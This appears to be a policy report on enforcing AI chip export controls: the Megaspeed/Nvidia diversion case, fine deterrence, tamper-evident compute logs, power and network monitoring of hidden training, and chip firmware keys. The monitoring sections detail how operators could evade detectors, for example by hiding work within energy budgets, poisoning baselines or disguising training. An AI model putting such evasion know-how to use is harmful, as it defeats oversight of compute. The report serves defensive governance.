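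The export regulations don't forbid a chip designer from shipping firmware with a hidden setting that makes a location check always pass. If BIS never asked about the firmware, the designer may not have lied, and if the chips were sold within the United States, there was no licence condition to break. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required exporters to report credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or deceived its location check, but this requirement was aimed mainly at tampering or deception by customers.

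The US Clean Air Act prohibits making, selling or installing a part if one of its main effects is to "bypass, defeat, or render inoperative" a vehicle's emission controls and the person knows or should know that this is its purpose. Regulators call such a part a *defeat device*, and the term includes software. When carmakers apply for permission to sell a model, they must also list and justify every feature that alters the emission controls. Some of these features are legitimate, such as those that protect the engine from damage.

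Volkswagen sold more than half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Outsiders first noticed the problem in 2013, when engineers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit research group, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both far exceeded the emissions limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars in 2015 and found they still failed. The state and federal regulators told Volkswagen they would not approve the next year's diesels without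 an explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his superiors and told the California officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company formally admitted this two weeks later. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements. It paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of the much larger cost of buying back cars.

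A chip regulator could copy some of this by banning any firmware, component or service whose main effect is to defeat a function that a compute rule requires. It could also require designers to list any code that makes the function behave differently for certain customers, in certain places or under test. The list matters because chips contain many debugging and test modes that engineers need, and under a ban alone, designers would have to guess which were legal. The laboratory tests that BIS now requires before some chips go to China are a good place to start, since a chip could be programmed to run slowly whenever it detects the test program.

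Catching a chip designer that cheated would be much harder than catching Volkswagen. Anyone can rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust without the company's help. An outsider can't walk into a data centre and check who is using the chips, and if a chip reports its own location, the report comes from the firmware under suspicion. Volkswagen also put its software in every car of the affected models, so the engineers needed to test only a couple of cars. A chip designer could send the altered firmware to a single customer, and tests on a thousand other chips would find nothing. Car regulators could also threaten to keep Volkswagen's next models off the market, while no American regulator has to approve an accelerator before it goes on sale in the United States.

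### Megaspeed, 2023 to 2026

Megaspeed began in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up a unit in Singapore. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed was soon buying Nvidia chips in large quantities, and by mid-2024 had committed to spend $2 billion on them over the next year. Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed, was little known in the industry and is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

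The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after finding suspicious activity while monitoring for possible chip diversion. Jensen Huang has since testified that he heard of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In May 2025, the investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. That month, Huang told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

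In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Commerce and Justice Departments gave this timeline in a joint statement of 16 November 2026, which dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* summarises. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement announces no charges against Megaspeed and does not explain Nvidia's decision.

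That decision seems to have stayed private for most of the next 17 months. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and had allegedly let Chinese companies use them or sent them on to China. On 13 October Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask for an investigation, although one had begun the year before. According to Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), US officials had reportedly found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian site linked to Megaspeed. The chips might have been waiting to be shipped elsewhere, or just to be installed.

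Nvidia described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud operating within US rules. It said its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products. Such visits can rule out diversion only if inspectors match serial numbers against everything the customer has bought, including through resellers.

Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in an interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget dates the interview to November 2025. According to *Šéf Nvidie vypovedal pred americkým senátom takmer tri hodiny* (2026), a report by the Slovak broadcaster STVR, Senator Elizabeth Warren placed such an interview two months before the December 2026 hearing. By either date, Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

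A more damaging report came out in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times claim that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips, either from Nvidia or through other companies, for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission.

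US export rules bar a supplier from selling controlled chips if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which can be inferred from willful avoidance of the facts. The Megaspeed case raises the question of how closely a supplier must check its customers. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, was helping Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted.

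Two House committees questioned him in private for nearly twelve hours on 1 December. He acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken some of Nvidia's chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang*, but he answered many questions by saying he did not know or could not recall. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia lawyer contradicts Huang in House inquiry* reports that he also said Megaspeed had not diverted chips as far as he knew, and that Nvidia had complied with US law.

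Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified the next day. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter had contradicted Huang and had known the answers to nearly all the same questions. Moolenaar told reporters that Teter had put Megaspeed on the list and that Nvidia had never removed it. He couldn't see how this fit with Huang's view that Megaspeed had done nothing wrong, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. Both interviews were private, so the public must rely mostly on the lawmakers' descriptions of them.

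At the public Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he had learned of the "no sell" decision "sometime later" and had heard the details behind it only that week. Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors. He answered that his earlier statements were truthful and reflected what Nvidia's investigations had found at the time.

### What Nvidia can be said to have known

The sales, the investigation, the June 2025 inspection and Nvidia's "no sell" decision are established, although the sales totals vary. Warren put Megaspeed's purchases at more than $4.5 billion, over twice the earlier estimate. Huang's own evidence also establishes that somebody has smuggled Nvidia chips into China, but the claim that Megaspeed did so is an allegation, which Megaspeed denies. The evidence for the shipments to Speedmatrix comes from press reports, which Nvidia partly accepted by answering that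 it had permission.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so. He may well be right, but the legal test does not require belief. A company that sees a high probability of diversion and chooses not to investigate has knowledge, even if nobody there reached a firm conclusion. The fact that Huang himself knew little does not settle the matter either, because Teter's knowledge can count as Nvidia's.

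The case against Nvidia is strongest for the months after Huang heard of the investigations. Megaspeed was a new company with Chinese origins and an obscure chief executive, and it was placing orders worth billions while under government investigation. Those are red flags by any reading of BIS's guidance. A prosecutor would want to know what Nvidia shipped between the time Huang heard and June 2025, and what it asked before shipping. For the later shipments to Speedmatrix, Nvidia's defence would depend mostly on the form of the permission. It would be good if Nvidia had a written licence that named the buyer, but poor if it had only an official's encouraging remark on the telephone.

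Nvidia has a reasonable defense of its conduct in the earlier period. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and cutting off every customer that officials look into would punish many innocent ones. Nvidia says it inspected the sites, and BIS asks exporters to look into red flags. Legal 500 notes that a supplier can stop selling to a customer before the government lists it, and Nvidia did so within about a month of the government's request for records.

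The dispute may also be partly about what counts as diversion. Senator John Kennedy said at the hearing that the main customers of Megaspeed's data centres were Chinese companies with links to China's defence ministry. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and those companies rented them, Nvidia could truthfully say that it had found no chips in China. Whether such rentals broke the rules before November 2026 depends on BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 text.

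Nvidia's decision to cut off Megaspeed also had less effect than it might have. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but export law imposes no similar general duty on a chip supplier that drops a customer. Although the government already knew about Megaspeed, other suppliers and resellers did not necessarily know that Nvidia had cut it off.

### Whether the fines are large enough

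The Export Control Reform Act sets the maximum civil fine for a violation at twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum (about $375,000 in 2025) if that is larger. Call the value of a sale V and the profit margin on it m. Let p be the chance that the government detects the violation, proves it and imposes the maximum. The company gains mV and expects to pay 2pV, so a fine deters it only if:

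p > m / 2

At a margin of 70%, the government would have to catch and fully punish more than 35% of such sales to deter them. Kennedy put Nvidia's margin on Megaspeed's chips at 75%, which raises the threshold to 37.5%. For a server maker with a 10% margin, the threshold is only 5%. The same fine is therefore a much weaker threat to the chip designer than to the companies that assemble and resell its products.

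BIS sometimes imposes the maximum. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments worth about $126 million to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty over sales to a Chinese military university and paid about $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties. BIS has also settled for far less relative to the value of the sales. In 2023 Seagate paid $300 million for sending Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of hard drives.

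| Case | Sales (million) | Penalty (million) | Penalty as a multiple of sales | Detection chance needed at a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1,100 | $300 | 0.27 | No chance is high enough |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45 | $140 | 3.1 | 23% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 | $252 | 2.0 | 35% |

Seagate's profit margin on hard drives was much less than 70%, and BIS said that the fine was more than twice its profit on the sales. But a company with Nvidia's margins would still profit after a Seagate-sized fine, even if the government caught every sale. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that export penalties under President Trump are eighteen times higher than under President Biden. The two recent cases suggest that BIS now seeks larger penalties when it settles, but they don't show how often it catches violators. Nobody knows that rate, because calculating it would require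 counting undetected violations.

This calculation leaves out several factors, some that raise the threshold and some that lower it. Delay weakens a fine, and Applied Materials settled in 2026 over shipments it made between 2020 and 2022. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, a fine paid five years later costs it about 38% less in present value, which raises the threshold from 35% to 56%. If a court confiscates the profit in addition to the fine, the threshold falls from 35% to about 26%.

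The largest correction is that, while chips are scarce, Nvidia can refuse an order and sell the chips to someone else at nearly the same price. Selling to a smuggler therefore earns it little extra, and even a small risk should deter it. That makes it less likely that Nvidia as a company set out to supply smugglers. Refusing a sale would lose Nvidia the full margin when supply catches up with demand, or when a product such as the H20 has few buyers outside China. A salesman whose bonus depends on one account may also lose a lot by refusing an order, even when Nvidia would not.

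Prison is a more direct threat to individuals, who face up to 20 years for wilful violations. According to the joint statement of November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling during Trump's current term. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) covers one of them, in which the Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty and the government seized $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Most defendants have been traders of this kind, but in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two others over servers that allegedly went to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

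BIS can also bar a company from exporting altogether. A ban would ruin a small reseller, but BIS could hardly ban Nvidia without halting much of the world's data centre construction, including American projects abroad. The reaction of investors may deter Nvidia more. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) puts Nvidia's loss of market value since October 2026 at over $2 trillion, far more than any fine. The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) gives a lower figure and mentions fears of an AI bubble, so the scandal probably explains only part of the fall.

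### What an employee can report

The cheapest way to raise the chance of detection is to persuade the company's employees to report violations. An employee who sees a colleague relabel a Chinese customer as Singaporean, or remove a server from the list before an inspection, can already report it to BIS's enforcement office. The Export Control Reform Act offers no reward for doing so and no specific protection against dismissal, though other laws fill some of the gap.

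If the supplier is listed on an American stock exchange, the employee can also give the Securities and Exchange Commission evidence that the company misled investors, for example by denying diversion that its managers knew about. The commission pays 10 to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and federal law protects the employee from retaliation. California, where Nvidia and Supermicro have their headquarters, protects employees who report suspected breaches of any federal rule to a government agency. An engineer who has found something in the firmware would need to share confidential technical material. A federal trade secrets law lets employees give such material to officials, in confidence, to report a suspected crime or other violation.

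A technician at a private cloud company in Malaysia may be the only person who has seen the servers leave, but has much less protection. American employment protections mostly don't apply abroad, and the company may have no investors to mislead.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would reward people for reporting the export violation itself. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would pay 10 to 30% of the fines it collected to people whose original information led to successful enforcement. For a fine the size of Applied Materials', the informant would receive between $25 million and $76 million. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass someone for making a lawful report.

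The bill still needs to pass the House of Representatives, and does not appear to have done so by early December. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists three chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and this bill is not among them. If it has not passed by the time a new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

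Even if the bill passes, it would pay a reward only when a violation leads to a fine. An engineer who found a hidden setting that makes a location check always pass might get nothing, because building in such a setting may not be illegal. Congress could make it illegal by adding a ban on defeat devices to the Chip Security Act.

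## Keeping records of compute use that the provider cannot rewrite

An investigator who suspects a data centre of serving a restricted customer will usually start with the data centre's own records. They are detailed, because the company needs them to bill customers and keep its machines running. But the company can change them, so a regulator needs a way to detect changes and evidence from other sources to compare them with.

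### What a compute provider already records

Heim and colleagues interviewed compute providers and read their privacy policies to find out what data they collect. The billing system records who the customer is, which chips it has and for how many hours. To monitor a cluster's health, providers record its power draw and the traffic between its machines. Some providers also read the chips' performance counters, which count events such as instructions executed. Providers don't normally keep or inspect a customer's code and data.

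Heim and colleagues judged it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter a provider's billing records. This helps when the customer is the suspect, but the provider can alter the records with ordinary access to its own database.

These records allow two estimates of how much computing a customer did. The *theoretical* estimate needs only the billing records:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

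Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a customer could have trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above that size, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI still uses the number. An H100 chip performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 34% utilisation, it does about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days (989 trillion × 7.776 million seconds × 0.34), so the customer would need about 38,000 chips to finish in that time.

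The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and number format. At 50% utilisation, 26,000 chips are enough. If the customer trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, 19,000 are enough even at 34%. A provider could therefore make a customer with 30,000 chips appear to be below the threshold by assuming 34% utilisation when the true figure was 50%, without removing any chips or hours from its records. The regulator can prevent this by setting the utilisation figure itself.

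The *empirical* estimate uses measured activity instead, for example by multiplying how busy each chip was by its peak speed and adding up the results. It is more precise but still gives an upper limit for any one training run, because a chip may also have been doing other work. Heim and colleagues advise providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer can split its training between two providers so that neither records a total above the threshold, but the rate may still show that the customer had enough chips to cross it.

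### How an append-only log works

An append-only log is one way to keep the unalterable record of changes that BIS already requires for digital copies. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A provider would use it as follows:

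1. On 1 March the provider writes its first entry, that customer A used 2,000 H100s for 24 hours, and computes the entry's hash.
2. On 2 March it writes the second entry, copies the first entry's hash into it, and computes the hash of the whole.
3. It does the same every day, so each new hash depends on all the earlier entries.
4. Every evening it sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as the regulator, who stores it with the date.

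In June the provider changes 2,000 to 200 in the first entry. That entry's hash no longer matches the copy stored in the second. The provider can update the second entry and every later one in a few seconds, but the new hashes will differ from the ones the outsider holds.

The outsider doesn't need to see the log. A hash reveals practically nothing about an entry, as long as the provider adds random characters to the entry before hashing it so that nobody can test a guess at its contents. The method is also cheap, and a company called Surety has used it since 1995, publishing hashes of its customers' documents in the New York Times, where no one can quietly change them.

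If the log matches the lodged hashes, the provider has not edited, removed or backdated an entry since it lodged them. But the hashes can't show that an entry was true when the provider wrote it. If customer A was in Shanghai and the provider wrote "Tokyo", the log would still match. It would also match if the provider left 2,000 machines out of the log, or edited an entry before sending out that evening's hash. The hashes also can't restore a log that the provider destroys.

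Even so, a provider that wants to lie has to enter the false record on the day the compute is used, before it knows what investigators will ask, and then keep its later entries consistent with the lie. It can no longer wait until a report is due and then relabel one long training run as forty small jobs.

### The securities industry's version

US law has required something similar of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves, since 1997. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) at first allowed them to keep electronic records only in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". In 2022 the SEC amended the rule to let firms use either that format or a system that allows changes. According to the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, such a system must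 be able to recreate the original record after someone modifies or erases it. The SEC required firms to comply with the amended rule from 3 May 2023.

The rule also covers firms that refuse to hand over their records. Under the older requirement, a firm had to give an outside party the ability to download its records, and that party had to promise regulators access (Davis Polk, 2022). Since the amendments, a senior executive of the firm can make the promise instead. The firm must also keep a backup or protect the records equally well in some other way (Davis Polk, 2022). For compute records, the outside party seems worth keeping, because an executive of a provider under investigation has a strong incentive to delay access.

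A compute rule would need to specify which records it covers more precisely than Rule 17a-4 does. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit trail covers the final records a firm must keep, such as its daily list of trades, not every version that existed during the day. That makes sense for a trading desk, but a compute provider could alter its usage data before producing the final monthly record. A compute rule should therefore also cover the raw readings from the machines.

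The rule's history also shows that employees can keep business discussions out of a secure archive. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in total because their staff had discussed business on personal phones, in text messages that never reached the archive.

### Comparing the log with outside records

To catch a false first entry, a regulator needs information from someone other than the provider. Sales records are probably the best place to start. The chip registry that Heim and colleagues suggest would cover every sale and transfer of advanced chips. If it shows that a provider bought 8,000 H100s and its log accounts for the hours of only 7,000, the provider has to explain what happened to the other 1,000. It might have sold them, left them in storage or used them for a customer it didn't want to record.

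The registry depends on sellers reporting honestly, and a chip designer may leave out some sales to keep a good customer. Chips that pass through resellers are also harder to trace. Comparison with the registry is least reliable for the TPUs that Google keeps for its own data centres, since there may be no sale to report. A regulator would have to ask the contract manufacturer how many it made.

Customers' records can expose other lies. If a provider books a Shanghai company's compute hours to a customer in Tokyo, the Tokyo customer's invoices and bank payments won't match the provider's records. This check fails if the customer is colluding with the provider, or if the provider and the AI developer are the same company and no money changes hands.

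Satellite images are useful for finding undeclared data centres. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large sites partly from images of their cooling equipment. But the images don't show who uses the chips or whether the halls are full.

A utility's electricity meter is more useful for checking whether the machines are running than for counting chips, which it cannot do exactly. An H100 server holds eight chips and has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, but *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which such servers peaked at 8.4 kilowatts. If a site's servers draw 10 megawatts, it could have about 7,800 chips running at the rated power or 9,500 at the tested peak. It could also have many more chips if some are idle, since an idle facility draws only 20 to 25% of its full power, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

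The electricity meter is more useful for finding large discrepancies. A provider that declares 2,000 H100s should need about 2.6 megawatts at most, plus cooling, so a bill for 10 megawatts would need an explanation. A very low bill is also suspicious if the provider has imported thousands of chips, because the chips may be somewhere else.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips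 use*, 2026).

The plan fills a large gap in Malaysia's rules. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, the country does not require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres name their users, although the industry estimates that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to send US-made AI chips out of the country.

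Operators would supply the figures themselves, but customs officers can check the imports and the utility knows how much electricity it sold. Together the figures could show that chips had arrived but never been switched on, as may have happened with the boxed chips at the site linked to Megaspeed. They would not show who was using the chips that stayed. The Vanguard USA reports that Tom's Hardware called it "virtually impossible" to count chips from power use alone, and noted that the minister had not said whether operators would disclose models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites.

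Johari later narrowed the plan to chips covered by US export controls. The government expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). For now, his ministry doesn't have details of the operators' customers in China. One analyst told the newspaper that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that companies that only rent out space and power for other people's machines may not know who the final users are.

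### How much computing a power meter can miss

A regulator could install its own power meter instead of relying on the utility's bill. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia's A100 to calculate how much work a dishonest operator could hide even from a perfect meter.

An operator can hide work because the energy cost of an operation varies. On the A100, an operation on 32-bit numbers cost about 13.5 times as much energy as one on 8-bit numbers, and the values of the numbers changed the cost by a factor of nearly two. An operator can run its declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. As a share of what the machine could do in its declared number format, the hidden work can therefore be no more than the smaller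 of these two limits:

energy limit = h × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) / r<sub>hidden</sub> + b

time limit = (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy a declared operation uses. r<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation uses, g is how many times faster the hidden work runs, and b allows for uncertainty about the machine's idle power.

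Suppose the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, at 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation, and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, at 0.51. The hidden work runs twice as fast, and b is about 0.26. The worst case is when the declared work takes up 42% of the machine. Energy then limits the hidden work to 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26, and time limits it to 0.58 × 2. Both come to 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity.

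That is a cautious upper limit, since a real schedule may not be able to combine all the least demanding conditions. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. They could reduce the limit to 5.9% only by giving the inspector much more power, including the ability to rerun the declared work under known conditions.

### Telling training from other work

Power readings give more information about what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls regularly. Running a finished model for users, called *inference*, produces a less regular pattern because requests arrive at random.

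Researchers published four tests of this in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of the chip's built-in readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip and devised 20 families of methods for disguising training, then tested whether a classifier could recognise disguises it had not seen before.

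In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200. The disguised training that was hardest to detect trained only a small part of a model and was mixed with decoy inference. A classifier often missed it until they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model.

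*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used an H200, but its detector was given no examples of AI training. It learned the pattern of the declared work and flagged anything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the periodic pattern of training in simulated readings from a whole data centre's power meter.

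| Study | Sensor | Main result | Training caught under the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings inside the chip | 98.2% of runs classified correctly, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's cable | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip's cable | All 188 hidden training episodes found, one false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
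| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training found within five minutes, 1% false alarms | At least 87% of day-long runs, 0.1% false alarms |

The choice of sensor matters more than the small differences in accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari's method works only if the operator can't forge the chip's readings or replay old ones. A cloud company can use it to check a customer who controls only the software on a rented machine, but a regulator can't use it to check the cloud company unless the chip itself protects the readings. The probes avoid this problem, but somebody has to install them on the cloud company's premises and make sure they stay there.

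Kimpson's method has the same weakness as an append-only log, because it compares everything with a starting record that the provider can corrupt. When he added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows of declared work used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and still raised no false alarms. An operator would need to run only 90 seconds of training while the inspector was recording.

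Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong when hidden training is rare. If a data centre runs 1,000 jobs in a month and ten are hidden training, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% means the classifier would flag about 30 innocent jobs and at most ten hidden training jobs. At least three in four alarms would be wrong. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator, so the regulator should ask questions about an alarm before imposing a penalty.

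However, disguising a training run slows it down or requires more computing. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that worked best against the data centre's meter required 93 to 267% more computing to train a model equally well. A company that needed two or three times as many scarce chips might decide against hiding a large run. But nobody has yet tested these methods on a real cluster of thousands of chips.

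These methods are little help in enforcing the November rule on remote access, because a Chinese company's training run looks the same on a power meter as a Japanese company's. Power readings would be more useful for enforcing a threshold that applies to everyone, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### What network traffic can add

Comparable error rates for network traffic don't seem to have been published. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart rate traffic between chips in a server as moderately feasible to use, but warn that it may not distinguish training from inference, because both spread work over several chips in the same way. They give a low rating to judging a job by the number of chips it uses, since an operator can split a large job into small ones.

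A regulator could check the provider's declarations using the traffic fingerprints proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. A device on the cables would hash the traffic and send only these hashes, the fingerprints, to the inspector. For each hash the inspector picks, the provider must produce the original data, which a separate secure facility checks against the declared work. If the provider has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random picks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

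A device that hashes the traffic on the building's network cables would improve on a log written by the provider, because the hashes come from the traffic and not from the provider's description of it. Nobody has built the device yet, though its designers think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving through the cables, but it would not stop the training itself, and someone would still have to make sure that nobody walked out with a disk.

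*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers taps between servers inside the data centre, which would store random samples of the traffic. These taps would reveal more about the work, but would have to handle around 100 gigabytes a second on each connection. Tapping the links between individual chips would be much harder.

### What the regulator needs to see

Customers have good reasons to object to this monitoring. Competitors would like to know when a company began a large training run and how many chips it used, and detailed measurements can reveal more than that. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a model's design and parameters, and even users' text, from physical signals or from the pattern of work inside a model. A regulator's probe could be used for spying, and foreign customers in particular may not trust an American agency with it.

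Most compute rules need much less information. To enforce the remote-access rule, a regulator needs to know who the customer is, who owns it, how many chips the customer has, where they are and when the customer used them. For a training threshold, the regulator also needs an estimate of the number of operations and some indication of whether the work was training. It doesn't need anyone's prompts, data or code. Coarser measurements can also be enough. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings, and a meter for a whole data centre may need only two readings a second.

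*Confidential computing* would hide the contents of the work from the provider too. The chip keeps the customer's code and data encrypted whenever they are outside a protected area, so the provider can't read them even though it owns the machine. The provider can still count the chips, the hours and the electricity, which is enough for the theoretical estimate. It may not be able to make the empirical estimate, because Nvidia's H100 turns off its performance counters in this mode to prevent leaks. A regulator that wanted to know which data went into a model would need the customer's cooperation and a signed statement from the chip. Heim and colleagues thought such proofs were promising but not yet ready for ordinary use.

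They also suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would spare most customers from being reported, and it would work well with an honest provider. But a dishonest provider would report nothing, and the regulator could not distinguish it from a provider with nothing to report. This approach would also miss a developer that rents 750 chips from each of five companies, none of which has reason to be suspicious.

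US banks must automatically report every cash transaction above $10,000, as well as anything suspicious. A compute rule could similarly combine routine reports with targeted checks. Providers would automatically report each large customer's name, owner and number of chips. They would keep the detailed usage records themselves and submit only hashes of them. If the regulator later had a reason to examine one customer's records, it could request them and compare them with the hashes to check that the provider had not changed them.

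The law would probably have to let a provider object before regulators inspect its records. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it gave the owners no way to have a neutral party review the demand. The court allows stricter inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms, but cloud computing is not obviously one of them. A provider that hasn't yet lodged hashes of its log with an outside party could rewrite the log while the demand is under review.

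## Firmware, signing keys and who can change what a chip enforces

A regulator that wants a chip to count its own operations or report its location has to rely on the firmware that does the counting and reporting. Today's accelerators protect that firmware well against tampering by customers, but the chip designer holds nearly all the cryptographic keys that this protection depends on.

Signing keys come in pairs. Whoever has the private key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody changes even one character of the file, the signature no longer matches.

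### From the fused key to the outside verifier

Nvidia publishes little about how its chips start up securely. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the process for the H100 from Nvidia's patents, its open driver code and the messages that pass between the driver and the chip. It has four main steps:

1. Identity. At the factory, each chip gets its own secret key, burned permanently into tiny fuses. Only a small security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to a genuine Nvidia chip. Nobody outside the chip should have the secret key, though a customer can't check whether the factory kept a copy.
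2. Start-up. Code that nobody can alter after manufacture checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if Nvidia signed it. That firmware checks the next piece in the same way, and so on through several small processors. Nvidia holds the private key that makes these signatures.
3. Measurement. The chip hashes its firmware and mixes some of the hashes with the fused secret to make another key, the attestation key. If that firmware changes, so does the key.
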